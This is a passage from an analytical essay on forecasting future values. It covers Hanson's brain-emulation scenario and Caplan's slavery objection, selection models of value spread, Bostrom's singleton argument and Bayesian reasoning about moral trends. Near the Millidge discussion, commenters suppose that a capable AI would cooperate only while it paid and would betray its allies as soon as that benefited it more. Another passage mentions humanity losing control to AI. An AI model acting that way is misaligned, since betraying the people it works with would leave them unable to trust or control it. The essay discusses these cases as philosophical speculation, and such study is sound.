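Alexander is also suspicious of Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will produce efficient institutions. He compares it to the reasoning of John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Those letters have survived competition despite being inefficient, and inefficient moral customs might too.

More fundamentally, ems might not stay human enough for any of the analogies to hold. Alexander thinks brain science would advance quickly once researchers could experiment on thousands of copies and restore any they damaged. Employers could then give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward. Such workers might never think about anything but the task. In that case Hanson would be right about wages, but ems would not have the kind of morality he describes.

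In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson gives fairly modest odds. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. If we take these figures at face value and suppose that the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, they imply a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. If that chance were only 1%, the analysis would have to be useful for nearly 10% of situations even when the assumptions were false.

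Hanson based his assumption about AI on informally asking AI experts how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They usually said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which would put human-level AI centuries away. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave much earlier dates. AI has since improved far faster than Hanson expected, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so his condition looks much less likely to be met than it did in 2016. This doesn't weaken his reasoning about what would follow if it were met.

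### Whom would employers copy?

On Econlib (2016), Caplan questioned whether Hanson's predictions would follow even if ems existed. He pointed out that Hanson often takes the way most people behave in some situation and infers that ems, being copied from people, would behave the same way. But Hanson also says that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they did, typical human behavior would be a poor guide to how ems would behave.

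Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. In another Econlib post, he argues that most humans would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. He thinks that, morality and law aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know how much they can do. With ems, an employer could find out by making a few dozen copies and threatening them with death, then demand as much from every other copy and punish any that fell short. Employers would also choose which brains to copy, and docile copies would be unlikely to rebel. Kinder treatment would cost more and more as the em economy grew.

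In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how well his forecasts matched what widely accepted theories imply, given his premises, and how he would rank against other social scientists who attempted the same task. Caplan replied on Econlib that everything depends on who gets emulated, which no standard theory covers. He said that if he was right about robot-like slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

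These two marks are more consistent than they seem. When hundreds of forecasts share an assumption about personality, one mistake in that assumption could make most of them wrong.

Hanson replied that he couldn't see how most of the book depended on docility. His examples were low wages, fast growth, career length, the effect of traffic on city size, delays in virtual reality, the use of spurs, and training a few workers and copying them many times. He seems right about these, but only the use of spurs has much to do with morality. An em's views on religion, love or honour depend on its personality, and on Econlib, Caplan called talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly". Caplan's objection therefore damages Hanson's moral forecasts much more than his economic ones.

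Hanson's main argument against slavery is that low wages remove most of the profit. Suppose that an em's hardware costs $100 a day. If free ems earn $110 a day, an owner saves only $10 by not paying them. But Hanson allows for wages of up to about four times the hardware cost. At $400, an owner would save $300, so his argument works badly at the top of this range.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether pain motivates skilled workers. Hanson thinks it probably doesn't do so well, because employers in advanced industries almost never use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if they did, and that fear of execution motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. He is right that how employers treat workers who can quit is poor evidence of how owners would treat workers who can't. The same doubt applies to Hanson's list of the traits of productive people, which comes mostly from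 free workers.

However, Caplan gives little evidence that the most useful workers would be robot-like. After reading about the economics of slavery at Caplan's suggestion, Hanson reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities. Some historical work supports him. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slave owners relied on pain for work that needed effort, and on rewards, including the hope of freedom, for work that needed care. Work in an economy of elite professionals would presumably need a lot of care.

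Caplan's version is also an if-then scenario, with its own moral predictions. On Econlib, he expects humans to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. So the same technology could lead to a society of proud and pious professionals or to a society of slaves whose owners feel no guilt. The outcome depends on an assumption that neither economist can take from standard theory. A forecaster who starts from "if ems are cheap" has to give each outcome a probability.

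They also disagree about whether ems would respect human property. Hanson hopes that they would leave humans alone, as we leave retired people alone, because robbing them would threaten the laws that protect everyone. Caplan replies that ems run so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a hundred generations would be

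$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

This calculation uses the same arithmetic as the five-step chain and has a similar weakness. It assumes that each generation's risk is 0.5%, whatever earlier generations did. A society that has respected a property rule for fifty generations may be less likely to break it in the next one, or more likely if it has forgotten the reason for the rule.

Caplan later tried a better way to settle the main dispute. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he went through five pages of the book and asked which forecasts would still hold if ems were robot-like. For example, Hanson had suggested that huge em cities would lead nations to merge, but Caplan thought robot-like ems might get only free-trade zones. A forecaster could do the same with the moral predictions and keep those that hold whether or not ems are robot-like.

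### When the "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann worries more about how people use such conditionals than about whether they are true. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised debates on using nanotechnology and related techniques to give people new mental and physical powers. He noticed that writers start a sentence with something that might just be possible and end it by treating that possibility as a supposed fact, with a consequence that seems to need attention at once.

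His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts drop the condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, which skips the question of whether the research could work.

Extrapolation can hide a condition in the same way. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the draft, it might approach that of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from controlling a machine by concentration to communicating thoughts as quickly as speech.

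That forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023 two American research groups reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. Nordmann could fairly reply that the devices decode attempts to speak and do not read thoughts.

Hanson's work shows some of the same slippage. In his summary of *The Age of Em* he says that the next era is "likely" to arise from brain emulations, but he told Horgan only that the scenario has at least a 1% chance. He writes about ems in the present tense and calls them our descendants. This makes the book easier to read, and he does state his odds, but a reader who remembers the descriptions and forgets the odds will be much more confident in the scenario than Hanson is.

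Nordmann's other main charge is that people waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. He wants more attention for things already happening, such as electrical stimulation of the brain, which was then treating tremors and depression but could also alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He contrasts the discussion of enhancement with the response to global warming. In that case, he says, people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water.

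The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a red herring. She thinks people should focus on the issues where attention protects or produces the most value, which are not always the current or most likely ones. A severe enough harm can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 10 lives, twice that of a 50% chance of losing 10. Roache also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

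This is a good answer to the claim that improbable futures never deserve attention. But it makes the probabilities more important, because someone who confuses a 1% chance with a 0.001% chance will get the priorities badly wrong. Nordmann's objection to the vanishing "if" is about this sort of mistake.

Grunwald's (2012) *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung*, a German book on how people use imagined technological futures, defends exploratory work against a later version of the charge. Nordmann and Arie Rip had written in 2009 that most ethical work on nanotechnology was too futuristic. Grunwald replies that they never counted how much of it was, and that much of it dealt with practical matters such as the health risks of tiny particles and the effects on poor countries. He also points out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which worries will prove justified.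 Progress in AI since 2007 supports this point, because one of Nordmann's examples of dwelling on the incredible was Bostrom's advice to consider that people might build intelligent machines within fifty years.

Grunwald's reply about scarce attention is less convincing. He says that Nordmann and Rip assume a fixed amount of attention, so that more for speculation leaves less for everything else. In his view speculative topics increased the total, because they attracted philosophers who would not otherwise have worked on nanotechnology. This is plausible, but he gives no figures to support it, although he criticises his opponents for not providing any.

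Grunwald does concede their point about stacked conditions. Writers discuss the effects a product might have if people used it in a certain way, when the product itself might exist only if research goes as planned. Often someone could assert the opposite at any stage with equal justification. He therefore wants the purpose of the work to depend on how speculative it is. Evidence about particles in food can guide regulation now, while early thinking about enhancement can only clarify concepts and prepare for later debates. He calls this second kind of work explorative philosophy, and in a later chapter he insists that it is not applied ethics and that its assumptions about the future need careful examination.

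Nordmann would accept some of this, since he has no objection to thought experiments as long as people learn from them without believing them. *The Age of Em* can be useful even to someone who thinks ems will never exist, because it makes the reader ask whether ending a copy is killing, and why. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, by the philosopher Diane Michelfelder, likewise argues that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. Such questions are helpful to a forecaster, but they don't show how likely any scenario is.

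### Which conditions deserve a scenario?

Forecasters cannot write a scenario for every condition, so they need some way to choose. One proposal is Hopster's requirement of positive support, from a mechanism or a precedent. Hopster starts from what he calls real possibilities, the states of affairs that could still develop from the way the world is at a particular moment. These change with time, so a remote possibility can become a close one. Since nobody knows all of them, forecasters have to work with realistic possibilities, the ones they judge to be real on the best available knowledge.

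A realistic possibility must both have this support and be compatible with what we know. Danaher's example of a silly possibility is a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. This is strictly compatible with what we know, but nothing supports it, so it fails Hopster's test.

A possibility can pass the test without being likely. Hopster says that a collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation should probably count as realistic, even though the UN's climate panel had judged it highly unlikely this century. He recommends that forecasters borrow the idea of storylines from climate science. These are consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with no probability attached.

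Scenarios about transformed futures can therefore pass this test. No society has run on emulated workers, or ems, so the whole scenario has no precedent. But Hanson describes a mechanism for making ems and another for driving down their wages, and near-subsistence wages have many precedents. The weakest part is the technology. Alexander noted in 2016 that researchers were struggling to simulate even a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons. In 2024 a large team published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Hopster doesn't specify how much support the test requires, so it is unclear whether brain emulation counts as an understood mechanism.

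The test does exclude the bare claim that future minds will be incomprehensibly great and their values incomprehensibly strange, because it gives no mechanism for any particular value. The claim might still be true, so a forecaster should leave some probability for outcomes that nobody has described.

An if-then scenario needs support for its moral outcome as well as for the condition that leads to it. Hopster suggests looking for the problems a society will face, because moral norms often develop as responses to problems of living together. This approach readily supports Hanson's prediction about mind theft, since cheap copying would create an obvious danger and people have moralised such dangers before. It could also help forecasters predict values that have no precedent. The forecaster in 1900 who missed sustainability could have asked what people would come to condemn if industry began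 to use up or poison the things they depended on.

Hopster adds that people who want to prevent harm should focus on value changes that would be both realistic and dangerous. An engineer, for instance, could look for value changes that would make a design harmful, and keep the design easy to alter. This is sensible for engineers, but it gives forecasters a biased sample. If a forecaster picks ten scenarios because they are alarming, their bad endings are not evidence that the future will turn out badly.

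A forecaster also has to judge a scenario as a whole, because it can be very unlikely even if every step is realistic. If each step has an 80% chance, ten steps have about an 11% chance of all happening, and twenty have about 1%. Hanson's prediction of religious ems requires the technology to work, AI to lag behind, governments to leave copying alone, employers to choose people with ordinary human personalities, and poverty without hunger to affect ems as poverty with hunger affected farmers. His prediction of low wages requires only the first three.

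## What can be inferred from competition and selection?

Hanson's prediction that ems will not mind ending a spur depends on selection, and the same reasoning works without ems. If people pass on their values, and some values help their holders multiply or grow rich faster than others do, those values will come to dominate. A forecaster can work this out without looking at the present trend in opinion, and may reach the opposite conclusion from someone who extends that trend.

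### How fast a value can take over

Suppose the holders of some value make up a share $x_0$ of the population and grow at a rate $g_A$ per year, while everyone else grows at $g_B$. If both rates stay constant, the share $x_t$ after $t$ years satisfies

$$\text{logit}(x_t) = \text{logit}(x_0) + (g_A - g_B)\,t$$

This is a straight line on the log-odds scale used for the opinion forecasts, and its slope is the difference between the two growth rates. A group that rises from 1% to 99% moves from −4.6 to 4.6 on that scale, or about 9.2 units.

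| Growth advantage per year | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 9,200 years |
| 2 percentage points | 460 years |
| 20 percentage points | 46 years |

A group that grows more slowly than its rival can become a small minority without shrinking. If it grows by 1% a year and its rival by 3%, it will be about 100 times larger after 460 years but will have gone from 99% of the population to 1%. The same arithmetic applies to shares of wealth or territory.

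Among present-day humans, selection is slow compared with persuasion. In the 94-society study, acceptance of homosexuality rose by about 0.065 log-odds a year. For births alone to produce that change, the number of people who accept it would have to grow 6.5 percentage points a year faster than the number who don't, and few human groups have ever outgrown others that fast.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 covers both forces. In a version for continuous time, let $z$ be how strongly someone holds a value and $g$ that person's growth rate. The population average $\bar z$ then changes at the rate

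$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt} = \text{Cov}(z, g) + E\left[\frac{dz}{dt}\right]$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, and is positive if people who hold the value more strongly also grow faster. The last term is the average change in the value itself, which occurs when people change their minds or their successors hold the value more or less strongly than they did. Suppose half of a population gives 10% of its income to strangers and grows by 1% a year, while the other half gives nothing and grows by 2%. Average giving starts at 5%, and selection at first lowers it by 0.025 percentage points a year. If a campaign persuades people to raise their giving by more than that each year, average giving will rise for as long as the campaign keeps working.

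So the prediction that the faster-growing value will dominate needs several premises, and it changes if one of them fails.

| Premise | Prediction if it fails |
|---|---|
| Values vary | Selection has no effect until a new variant appears |
| People pass values on faithfully | A lasting mixture, or drift in no particular direction |
| Holding the losing value slows growth | Selection leaves that value alone |
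| Nobody coordinates to stop the competition | The outcome depends on what the coordinators want |
| Conditions last long enough | The population stops partway, then starts towards a different winner |

### The spread of farming

All of these premises plausibly held when farming replaced foraging. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were less well nourished than foragers and had more disease. Most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen, but no one in the Stone Age could coordinate the whole world.

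Assadi calls a future like this "evolutionary", meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. It need not be bad, and it can include competition that people created on purpose, such as elections.

The example also shows how much a forecaster has to know. Someone who compared the food yields of foraging and farming could have predicted that farmers would displace foragers. To predict that the farmers' descendants would accept kings and forced labour, they would also have needed a theory of which values help a farming society to grow, and even Ian Morris developed such a theory only in retrospect.

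### Intelligence without enjoyment

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He argues that the record is weak evidence because of a selection effect. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and would look back on a long history of success. He adds that progress might not continue even if it was nearly inevitable in the past.

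In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, some people become uploads (his word for ems), and engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different people. Uploads start to pay for abilities they used to have themselves, renting arithmetic from one company, hiring a language module to phrase their thoughts, and eventually letting a certified "executive module" make their personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out to their rivals. The resulting society could be rich and brilliant but contain no one who is conscious. It might still have strict contract rules, but no one would feel wronged when someone broke a contract with them.

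In the other scenario, consciousness survives but nearly everything that people enjoy disappears. The fittest workers are those who do repetitive work without stopping, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They have no use for humour, games, friendship or art.

Bostrom takes these scenarios seriously because human desires are badly adapted to present conditions. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone does. If conditions stayed as they are, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. He also thinks people are prosperous today only because the economy has grown faster than the population, and that it would no longer do so if uploads could copy themselves without limit.

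Bostrom has three doubts about the hope that play and art would survive as signals. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can grow one, and human displays of wit may have spread for a similar reason. First, many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information with fewer resources, much as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Third, extravagant displays are not always worth having, as with the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

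These are good reasons not to rely on signalling, but they don't make either scenario likely. Bostrom admits that human-sized bundles of abilities may be the most efficient, because a mathematics module might have to fit the language module it works with. He says we have no strong reason to think the conditions for his scenarios will or won't hold.

### Does kindness cost anything?

The commenter who recommended analytical methods in 2008 argued that competition disfavours concern for the much less able if it means giving resources to people who will predictably never return any. Charity that aims only to do the most good would probably not survive, though charity that wins status for the giver might. The commenter added that after a singularity, anything less than optimal might be barely viable.

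Another participant doubted that competition was increasing. People constantly complain that it is, but they may just be noticing it more, and it seems easier now than in the past to live a pleasant life without competing much. This is true of rich countries, but it is weak evidence about a society of uploads. Bostrom's account explains both why life is easy now and why it might stop being easy.

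The same participant argued that morality can be an advantage because people want to deal with someone who can prove their trustworthiness in ways that are hard to fake. This is a strong argument that honesty will survive, but a much weaker argument that compassion will, since a trader can keep every promise and still give nothing to people who have nothing to offer.

In the keynote talk *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) makes a broader case for optimism. He points out that kindness and love evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He also denies that competition has to end with one winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean but remain extremely diverse. Through what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes common, because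 others gain by specialising against it.

A small change to the model shows the effect. Instead of a constant growth advantage, let the advantage depend on the value's share $x$:

$$g_A - g_B = a - bx$$

The value spreads while it is rare and stops spreading at $x = a/b$. If the advantage starts at 2 percentage points and would reach −2 once everyone held the value, then $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, and the share holding it settles at half the population. Ruthlessness could work like this if ruthless people do well among trusting people but badly among each other.

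Millidge describes three cases in which his argument would fail. An agent stronger than all the others combined would not need allies. Agents that could read each other's minds would have little need for norms against cheating. And people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate every time whether stealing would benefit them. Machines that could calculate this might cooperate for as long as it benefited them, but they would not have moral values in the philosophical sense.

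Several people who replied to the talk thought this last possibility was the most likely. One argued that a capable AI would need no instinct for friendship, because it could work out when to cooperate and would betray its allies as soon as that benefited it more. Another pointed out that humans cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

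In Danaher's terms, selection supports a prediction about who will count morally. The prevailing norms will probably give some protection to those who can help or harm others, whatever else those norms contain. Competition alone gives much less protection to those without that power.

### Compete now, enjoy later

A patient agent could avoid the competitive disadvantage of kindness by postponing it. Someone who wants to fill the universe with art could spend a thousand years gathering resources as ruthlessly as any rival, and start on the art once the competition is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values can copy any successful strategy in this way. If the assumption holds, competition doesn't favor particular values, so the winners could want anything.

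In one online exchange about this, a sceptic replied that the agent has to make sure its successors still want the art, while agents who don't mind what their successors want can skip the checking, copy themselves freely and try riskier designs. An opponent answered that checking takes little effort for a superintelligent mind, and that once it has worked out how to build faithful successors, it doesn't have to solve the problem again. The sceptic thought it might have to solve the problem again for each more powerful design.

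How far a lineage falls behind by taking care to preserve its values depends largely on whether this uses resources once or continually. Suppose a careful lineage and a careless one start with equal resources. If the careful one uses half of its resources to solve the problem once, its share of the total falls from 50% to 33% and stays there. If it instead grows one percentage point a year more slowly forever, its share falls to 1% in about 460 years. The careless lineage would not preserve any particular values either, so the population would end up with whatever values happened to help growth, and with little attachment to them.

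In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often conflate. The first is races that leave everyone worse off. For example, rivals might waste resources rushing to settle space. All of them would prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith is more worried about the second problem, agents that enjoy the race. He imagines "locust-like" agents who want only to consume and expand, and who would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wants to use the galaxy for something else can match that strategy without destroying it, and the locusts have no reason to agree to stop.

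Carlsmith also mentions less exotic values that could be a handicap, such as refusing to lie, refusing to use methods that cause suffering, having to protect fragile humans, and stopping to reflect. These seem more relevant to a moral forecast than locusts do, because many people already hold such values and accept disadvantages because of them. He concedes that choosing an opponent designed to beat good values is "a little cheat-sy", since such an agent may never exist.

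The size of the problem also depends on how easily an attacker can take what others hold. A reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so put the expected loss from ignoring locusts at roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare.

### Faithful copies

Bostrom uses the Hutterites, a North American Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, as an example of how a belief can raise fertility. He reports an average of nine children per woman. Their population grew from about 440 in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, or roughly 4% a year. If it had kept growing three percentage points faster than the rest of the world's, Hutterites would have made up half of humanity by about 2370, but their families became much smaller.

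The model can allow for people who leave. If the faster-growing group has an advantage $s$ but loses a share $u$ of its members to the other group every year, its own share settles at

$$x^* = 1 - \frac{u}{s}$$

With a birth-rate advantage of 2 percentage points and losses of 0.5% a year, the group's share of the population levels off at 75%. If it loses 2% a year or more, it dies out despite its higher birth rate. A forecast based only on birth rates can therefore be wrong about which group will prevail.

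New technology might stop these losses. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that values have kept changing partly because people die and cannot decide what the next generation will believe. Digital minds need not age, and their makers could choose their preferences. A government could also have an AI enforce a constitution, and keep a copy of the original AI to check later versions for drift.

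Hanson (2022) had already objected to an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, noting that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but their values often change, as do people's during their lives. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it still degrades. These examples show that a long life isn't enough to keep values stable. They are weaker evidence that values would change under a government that deliberately compares its AI with a stored original, since no city or firm has been able to make such a comparison with its founders.

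In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist doubts that any regime could last while its subjects reproduce with mutation and selection, because they could evolve to resist it better over tens of thousands of generations. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could prevent copying errors almost entirely, for instance by checking every copy before running it. But he expects new character types would still arise through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and that stopping all of these would require a completely static society.

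Selection can continue even if every copy is exact. If the starting population contains different values, exact copying makes selection more effective, because the descendants of the fastest growers all keep their ancestors' values. Bostrom points out that some people alive today would happily upload, give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could. Their descendants would take over even without copying errors. To prevent this, someone would have to make the whole population alike or limit how much some members could multiply.

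### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Since preventing every dangerous variant looks hopeless, Bostrom proposes changing which variants do best. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. In the simple model, if the outsourcers have an advantage of 2 percentage points, a policy that closes the gap keeps each group's share constant.

He gives three reasons not to leave this to individuals who would pay to preserve what they value. Stronger competitors may rob these individuals, or get governments to change the law against them. The individuals' own values may drift. And the survival of such minds into the far future is a public good, so a million people could all want it and each leave the others to pay for it.

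A single country could not control evolution for long either. Its taxes would make it less productive than countries that cared only about growth, and selection would start again among countries. It might drop the policy early if it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself.

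The conclusion follows if the default course is as bad as he supposes and less productive countries cannot protect themselves. He doesn't claim to know that the default is bad, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

Assadi sees other ways out. Independent parties sometimes coordinate without a government over them. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for example, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots, rotated daily and enforced the system themselves. Strong defences could also let a group ignore competitors. Some foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

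If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these protections, its probability has a lower bound:

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M)$$

Here $E$ is an evolutionary future, $W$ a world government, $M$ strong multilateral coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage. All four are conditional on humanity neither going extinct nor losing control to AI first. The result is a lower bound because a protection can exist and still fail. For example, a world government might last a million years and then break up, with most of the future still to come.

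Assadi gives no figures, but thinks that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one protection will exist. I agree, but this doesn't require great confidence in any particular protection. A forecaster who gives each protection a 63% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of $0.37^3$, or about 5%. If each chance is 30%, the bound is about 34%. Anyone who accepts the strategy-stealing assumption can reject the formula's starting point, since patient agents might compete fiercely and still get the future they wanted.

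A defensive advantage would also make the outcome depend heavily on who owned what at the start. Forethought suggests that if defenders can easily hold star systems, the initial distribution of ownership could last indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts. Bostrom would count it as a disaster if agents that enjoy nothing claimed most of the unowned resources first, even if everyone else survived and their numbers did not fall.

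Competition might make values converge in the long run, but Hanson expects them to converge much sooner if people give a central body the power to regulate competition. He suspects that many supporters of such a body want to lock in present values because they fear those values would lose the competition. If he is right, forecasters who expect strong coordination should study the values of the people likely to control it, and can largely ignore which values grow fastest.

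### Enough time

Selection also requires conditions to stay the same while it works. Assadi argues that recent technological change has been too fast for the best-adapted institutions at one level of technology to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. This fits the model, in which a value would have needed a growth advantage of about 3.7 percentage points a year to go from 1% to 99% in the roughly 250 years since the industrial revolution began. So the survival of competitively disadvantageous values in rich countries is little evidence of whether they would survive a long period without new technology. If progress eventually slows, selection could have time to remove them.

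Selection might act quickly among uploads. Suppose that one kind of upload doubles in number every ten days and another every eleven. The faster kind would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about four years. No population could grow that fast for so long, since the faster kind would have to double about 146 times and resources would run out long before then. But the shares would change in the same way if the total stayed fixed and new copies replaced old ones at rates that differed by the same amount. Governments that began to negotiate a limit on copying only after they noticed the change would have very little time to agree on one.

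## Will better knowledge and reasoning push morality in a known direction?

Selection can change a society's values without anyone reasoning about them. Many people who forecast future morality assume, more hopefully, that later generations will know more and think more carefully, so their morals will improve in a direction we can already see. In the 2008 thread on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that this idea undermines itself, because if people could predict much about future morality, that would be strong evidence that moral change does not come from new information. Predictable share prices would likewise be evidence that information does not move them.

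Share prices are hard to predict because traders act on what they expect. If they learn today that a company will report record profits tomorrow, they buy today, so the price rises before the report comes out and only a surprise can move it afterwards. In *Info Has No Trend*, Hanson extends this reasoning to music, clothes, language and almost any other common behaviour. When he sees a long trend, he looks for a cause other than new information. For morality he suggests rising wealth and longer lives, since old, rich people may have different morals from young, poor ones.

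### Deferring to a better-informed future

Let $W$ be the claim that some practice is wrong, and let $P_t(W)$ be how confident someone is of it today, as a probability. She expects to learn one of several possible facts, $e$. If she is rational, her confidence after learning $e$ will be whatever she now thinks it should be given $e$, so

$$P_t(W) = \sum_e P_t(e)\,P_t(W \mid e) = E_t\left[P_{t+1}(W)\right]$$

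Her expected future confidence equals her present confidence. If she expected to become more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

Suppose she eats meat but is 70% sure that a better-informed future will condemn it. She would also accept that future's verdict, whichever way it went. Her confidence that eating meat is wrong should then be

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

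So she should already be 70% sure that it is wrong. The answer changes if she trusts the future's verdict less.

| Her attitude to the verdict | Chance it is wrong if the future condemns it | Chance it is wrong if the future accepts it | Her confidence today that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers completely | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Defers partly | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Ignores it | 10% | 10% | 10% |

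Ilya Somin's attitude to forced labour is close to the one in the last row. Animals are a harder case for him, because he gave at least a 50% chance that opinion would move strongly in their favour and found it hard to explain the trend without supposing that the view behind it might have some merit. Hanson's argument implies that someone in that position should already have moved somewhat towards the view he rejects.

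Hanson tests whether people really believe that information is the main cause of moral change by asking them to imagine the full range of moralities the future might have, in every direction. Those who would not, on average, accept future judgements that differ from their own don't really believe it. One commenter, who did not regard cats as persons, tried the test on that view and decided that they would probably accept a different future judgement.

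The rule concerns averages, so a rational person can still predict which way her opinion will probably move. Suppose she is 70% sure that legalising some practice is harmless, and thinks any harm would come to light within ten years, with each year equally likely. After five years without any sign of harm, her confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

After ten it reaches 100%. A steady rise was the most likely course from the start, balanced by a 30% chance of a sudden collapse. So one long liberalising trend is compatible with people learning from experience. But if people started out 70% sure on many such issues, about 30% of the trends should collapse.

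### How a trend could appear anyway

Given what she knows, a person should not expect her confidence in a belief to rise or fall on average, but someone who knows more may be able to predict how it will change. A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. Anyone who is sure that cryonics works can expect most people to bitterly regret burying their dead once they learn that it does.

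Moral arguments could spread in the same way. Suppose that 20% of a population has heard a decisive argument against some practice, and that 10% of the rest hear it each year. The share who accept it after $t$ years is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^t$$

This rises from 20% to 72% in ten years. Each person changes their mind because of something new to them, but anyone who knows the two starting figures can predict the total.

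Hanson accepts that delays like this can let a minority foresee a trend briefly. But people who have not heard the argument can notice that it convinces nearly everyone who hears it, which gives them a reason to believe its conclusion. A delay can explain less the longer the trend lasts and the more people know about it. Hanson is also suspicious when a large fraction of people think they have unusually good information.

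Another commenter proposed an explanation that combines information with bias. Suppose there is good evidence that people should treat animals better, but most people resist it to varying degrees. As evidence accumulates, more resistant people come to accept the conclusion, and the few who accepted it early can predict that it will spread. This works only because most people respond to evidence more slowly than they should. The theory also appeals to anyone with a moral cause, since it implies that their opponents will eventually agree with them. A forecaster would need a way to tell which side is biased that doesn't depend on already agreeing with one of them.

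Poll results can shift in a predictable direction even when no one expects their own confidence to change on average. If everyone is 60% sure that a practice is acceptable, they may all tell a pollster that it is. If decisive evidence arrives next year, there is a 60% chance that they will all still say so and a 40% chance that none of them will. The expected poll result then falls from 100% to 60%, while expected confidence stays at 60%. But this would produce a single jump, so it can't easily explain decades of steady movement.

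A commenter called Stuart predicted that future brain research would show exactly where people lack free will, and so weaken moral ideas that depend on it. Hanson's argument raised the question of why Stuart hadn't already changed his mind. Stuart said that he preferred his present, coherent morality to a vaguer one, and would wait until brilliant people had worked out a replacement. Hanson thought Stuart was defending overconfidence. That criticism seems fair about belief, since Stuart could already be less sure that people deserve blame. But Stuart had a reasonable point about conduct, because a judge who knows that some judgements of blame are mistaken may still not know which ones to change.

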